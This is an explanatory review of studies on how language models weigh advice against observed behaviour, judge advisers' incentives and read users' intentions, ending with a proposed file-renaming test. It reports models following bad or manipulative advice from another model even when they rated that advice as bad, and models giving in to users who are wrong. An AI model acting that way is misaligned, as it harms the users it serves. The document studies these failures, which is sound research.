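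Learners often have to work out a speaker's motives from the message itself. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who infers the facts and the speaker's bias together from what the speaker chose to say. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (2026), Alister, Ransom and Perfors adapted the rectangle game from research on teaching and found limits in how people reason about random and deliberately misleading clues.

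### Advice and spied answers

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models treat deliberate messages differently from observed behaviour. It uses a game from the psychologists Robin Watson and Thomas Morgan. Player 1 sees a picture of blue and yellow circles and estimates how many more are blue. Player 2 makes the same estimate from a harder picture with the same answer. Player 2 is then shown either a number that Player 1 offered as advice or Player 1's real guess, and can revise their estimate. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (Watson and Morgan, 2024) reports that when people played for competing rewards, advice became less honest and Player 2 relied less on the number they were shown.

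GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles, with 30 runs of 20 pictures in each condition. Like people, both models moved their estimates further towards a spied guess than towards advice. They also moved further when the players shared rewards than when they competed for them, and the type of reward affected the models more than it affected people. When the models reasoned in writing first, they moved more than 60 per cent of the way in three of four cases, whereas people moved 34 per cent of the way towards advice and 37 per cent towards spied guesses.

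The distinction was easy to make because the models were told in the instructions that advice did not have to be honest and that spying always revealed Player 1's real guess. An assistant watching a screen has to notice for itself whether its principal is trying to tell it something.

The game also can't show why a message might deserve more weight than an observation. Player 1 can pass on only one number, so even an honest adviser has little to add to the spied guess. A teacher, by contrast, can choose among many things to show, and the learner gains from that choice. The shared reward was also an odd test of cooperation. Both players earned a dollar if either was right, so Player 2 could never gain by copying a spied guess. If the guess was right, they had already won, and if it was wrong, so was the copy. The models evidently relied more on a partner than on a rival, but they didn't use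 the best strategy for the shared reward.

### How far to trust a recommendation

For their second experiment, Wu and colleagues used a model of how much a listener should believe advice, from Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. It assumes that a speaker cares about a mixture of her own reward and the listener's:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

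Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. The speaker is more likely to give a piece of advice the more joint reward she expects from it:

P(advice) ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward)

A higher β means she more consistently gives the advice she prefers. The listener reasons backwards from the advice using Bayes' theorem, as a learner does from a teacher's examples.

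Suppose a man has to choose between two credit cards, one worth 1 to him and the other nothing, and he has no idea which is which. His neighbour, who expects him to take her advice, recommends the first. She weighs his interests and her own equally, so λ is 0.5, and β is 4. If she gains nothing from his choice, he should be 88 per cent sure the first card is better. If she earns a bonus worth 1 to her when he takes it, he should be only 66 per cent sure, because she would now recommend that card half the time if the other one were better for him. If she gave his interests more weight, with λ at 0.9, the bonus would lower his confidence only from 97 to 96 per cent.

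People's judgments follow this pattern closely. Oktar and colleagues asked 626 American adults about recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine, from four advisers with four levels of incentive each. Average ratings for the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the researchers fitted three of the model's parameters to the same ratings. In a second experiment, with 555 people, adviser and listener shared the payoff, and higher incentives made people more trusting. The model predicts this, but a simple rule of distrusting anyone who stands to gain does not.

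Wu and colleagues gave the same scenarios to ten language models and asked each one to rate how benevolent the adviser was, how attractive the incentive was and how good the recommended option was. They then compared each language model's rating of the option with the rating the rational model would infer from the other two.

| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
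|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The four large models that answer without a built-in reasoning stage did best. The three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did worse, especially in an assistant's usual role, when a user asked for help with advice they had received. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model fell from 0.793 when the advice was for the model itself to −0.141 when it was for a user. But Wu and colleagues limited the reasoning models to 750 tokens, a few hundred words, which may have cut their reasoning short.

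A high correlation also doesn't show that the overall level of trust is right, because a language model that rated every recommendation 20 points too high would score just as well.

### Real advertisements

The models' match with the rational model nearly disappeared with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsor messages from YouTube videos, had GPT-4o remove the brand names, and asked three of the large models the same kinds of question. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlations with the rational model ranged from −0.011 to 0.190. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the YouTuber's intentions and incentives raised all 12 correlations, eight of them reliably, but the highest was only 0.312.

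Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in real messages distracts the models, because the rational model fitted the shortest quarter of the transcripts better than the longest. With GPT-4o, for example, the correlation under one prompt was 0.386 for short transcripts and −0.001 for long ones. That comparison is shaky because a quarter of the correlations are zero to about 15 decimal places, which noisy ratings wouldn't produce. The rational model may have predicted the same value for every advertisement in those cases.

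These results don't show that the models believed the advertisements. In the scenarios, advisers ranged from strangers to romantic partners and bonuses from nothing to $1,000, whereas every YouTuber was a stranger with a sponsor. Because the YouTubers' motives varied so little, other things, such as what the message said about the product, were bound to matter more. Wu and colleagues also had no human ratings of the advertisements and no measure of product quality.

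In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks with right answers, such as choosing the best offer from a list that included a scam. Another model sent advice with every decision. Bad advice lowered the success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and good advice raised it by 19.9. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, the average was −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good. The models often followed advice even though they rated it as bad when asked.

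A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 of the lost points. A program that kept the advice out of the model's deliberation, and followed it only if a separate rating was favourable enough, recovered 36.4. Both also reduced the models' gains from good advice, by 15.6 and 17.2 points respectively.

### Suspicion of a teacher

In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out to apply Wu and colleagues' three tests to teaching. In their version of the circle game, a student translating a difficult sentence receives either a teacher's correction or a translation the teacher accidentally revealed. They report that models judge teaching better when the prompt explains how to reason about a teacher's aims and incentives.

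Their figures are not usable evidence for this. All 30 correlations they report for ten models judging language tutors match, to the third decimal place, those Wu and colleagues found for credit cards, houses and medicines. Another 16 figures, supposedly for real teaching material, match those for the YouTube advertisements. Two different experiments would not produce the same numbers, so there is no sound baseline to compare the new prompt with.

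The first test's scoring is also wrong for teaching. A model scores higher the less it learns from a correction compared with the accidental translation, even when teacher and student share a goal. That makes sense when the correction comes from a rival, who may lie. But a student with a good teacher should learn more from the correction, because the teacher chose it to fix the student's mistake.

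### Reading an intention inside the model

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked inside six open models for the gap between recognising an intention and acting on it. The messages came from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some said they were proud of it and wanted it acknowledged, while others asked for blunt criticism. Both kinds ended in the same words.

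A language model processes text in successive layers, each producing a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero indicates one intention, and a total below zero indicates the other. Kwon set the weights using messages whose intention was known, then tested the probe on messages with different wording. The probe reached 100 per cent accuracy in all six models. In one of them, it was right 74 per cent of the time at the sixth layer and every time at the 24th. A classifier that only counted words was right 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the sender only implied the intention, for example by saying the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, the probe was right 87 to 95 per cent of the time and the word counter 65 per cent.

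Three of the models often failed to act on this. When senders wanted only acknowledgement, these models respected that wish 57 to 65 per cent of the time and otherwise offered feedback. The other three respected it 82 to 93 per cent of the time.

A successful probe shows that a simple sum can extract information about the intention from the model, but not that the model uses that information. To test whether it does, Kwon altered the numbers inside one model while it wrote its reply, pushing them towards the pattern for "wants acknowledgement". The model then respected the wish 98 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent. Random changes of the same size had less effect.

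But the same push also cut requested feedback from 77 to 7 per cent of replies in one model and from 80 to 12 per cent in another. Kwon argues that the push changed the intention the model acted on, because its direction was nearly unrelated to the direction that separated replies with feedback from replies without. However, the replies would look much the same if the push had simply switched feedback off.

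Telling the model exactly what the sender wanted worked almost as well as the push, at 93 per cent. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 45 per cent.

Every message in this study was addressed to the model, so the probe distinguished between two kinds of request, not between teaching and incidental behaviour. The same method could be used to study the second distinction, with recordings in which the principal performs the same action with and without intending to teach.

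### An assistant watching someone work

None of these experiments tested an assistant that watches its principal for hours. The models received a short scenario, a single message or a piece of advice labelled as such, and responded immediately. During a working day, most of what an assistant sees is not a message. A lesson may last ten seconds, and the assistant may not need it until hours later.

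The file-renaming case could be a better test. Researchers would record three hours of someone's ordinary work, including a minute in which she renames six scanned invoices. They would make five versions of the recording that differ only in what happens as she starts renaming.

| Version | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing | How far the assistant generalises from behaviour alone |
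| Noise | A loud notification sounds | Whether anything striking has the same effect as a cue |
| Colleague | She says "Max, watch this" to a colleague on a call | Whether a lesson for someone else counts |
| Assistant | She says "Iris, watch this", using the assistant's name | Whether an ostensive cue changes what the assistant learns |
| Request | She says "Iris, open the next one" | Whether being addressed is enough without being taught |

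Later she asks the assistant to save four new files, without saying what to call them. They are another invoice for the same folder, an invoice for a different folder, a contract, and a photograph for a folder she shares with other people. The researchers count how often the assistant uses her pattern for each. They also ask it to list the six names she typed. If it lists them equally well in every version, better memory can't explain any difference in how widely it applies the pattern.

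Many people put the date first in file names, so an assistant might do so without having learned it from the recording. Some recordings should therefore use a less common rule, such as starting with the invoice total, and another version should contain no renaming.

A literal learner would name the new files the same way in all five versions. If cues work only by raising attention, the notification should have much the same effect as "Iris, watch this". An assistant that recognises a lesson should apply the pattern in other folders more often after "Iris, watch this" than after the notification or the request. The colleague version is harder to predict, because a lesson for Max is also evidence of a rule, but that rule may apply only to Max.

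Counting how often the assistant generalises after a lesson isn't enough, because an assistant that always generalises would get full marks. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, dealt with a similar problem when they tested whether seven models gave in to users who were right more readily than to users who were wrong. They used signal detection theory, which separates telling two situations apart from a general readiness to say yes:

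d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

In the file test, H would be the share of files in other folders that the assistant names her way after a lesson, and F would be the same share after she renames files without comment. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50 per cent at 0 and 84 per cent at about 1. A higher d′ means the assistant distinguishes the two situations better, and a negative c means it generalises readily in both.

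Suppose one assistant uses the pattern for 90 per cent of these files after a lesson and 80 per cent after silent renaming, which gives a d′ of 0.44 and a c of −1.06. A second assistant uses it for 60 per cent after a lesson and 15 per cent after silent renaming, which gives a d′ of 1.29 and a c of 0.39. The first assistant applies more of her lessons, but mostly because it generalises from nearly everything she does.

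The two measures would also show whether a prompt helps. Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when re-examined. This mostly made GPT-6 Luna less willing to give in to anyone, right or wrong, without improving its d′. A prompt such as "notice when the user is teaching you" might likewise make an assistant generalise more from everything.

The researchers should repeat the test with the renaming in a ten-minute recording. If the cue matters there but not in the three-hour version, the assistant can use the cue but misses it in the longer recording. They should also ask the assistant, in separate runs, whether she was showing it something. Robinson and colleagues' models judged advice better than they acted on it, so the assistant might answer correctly and still not name the files accordingly. Finally, people should do the shorter version,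 since nobody can say in advance exactly how far the assistant should generalise from six renamed invoices.
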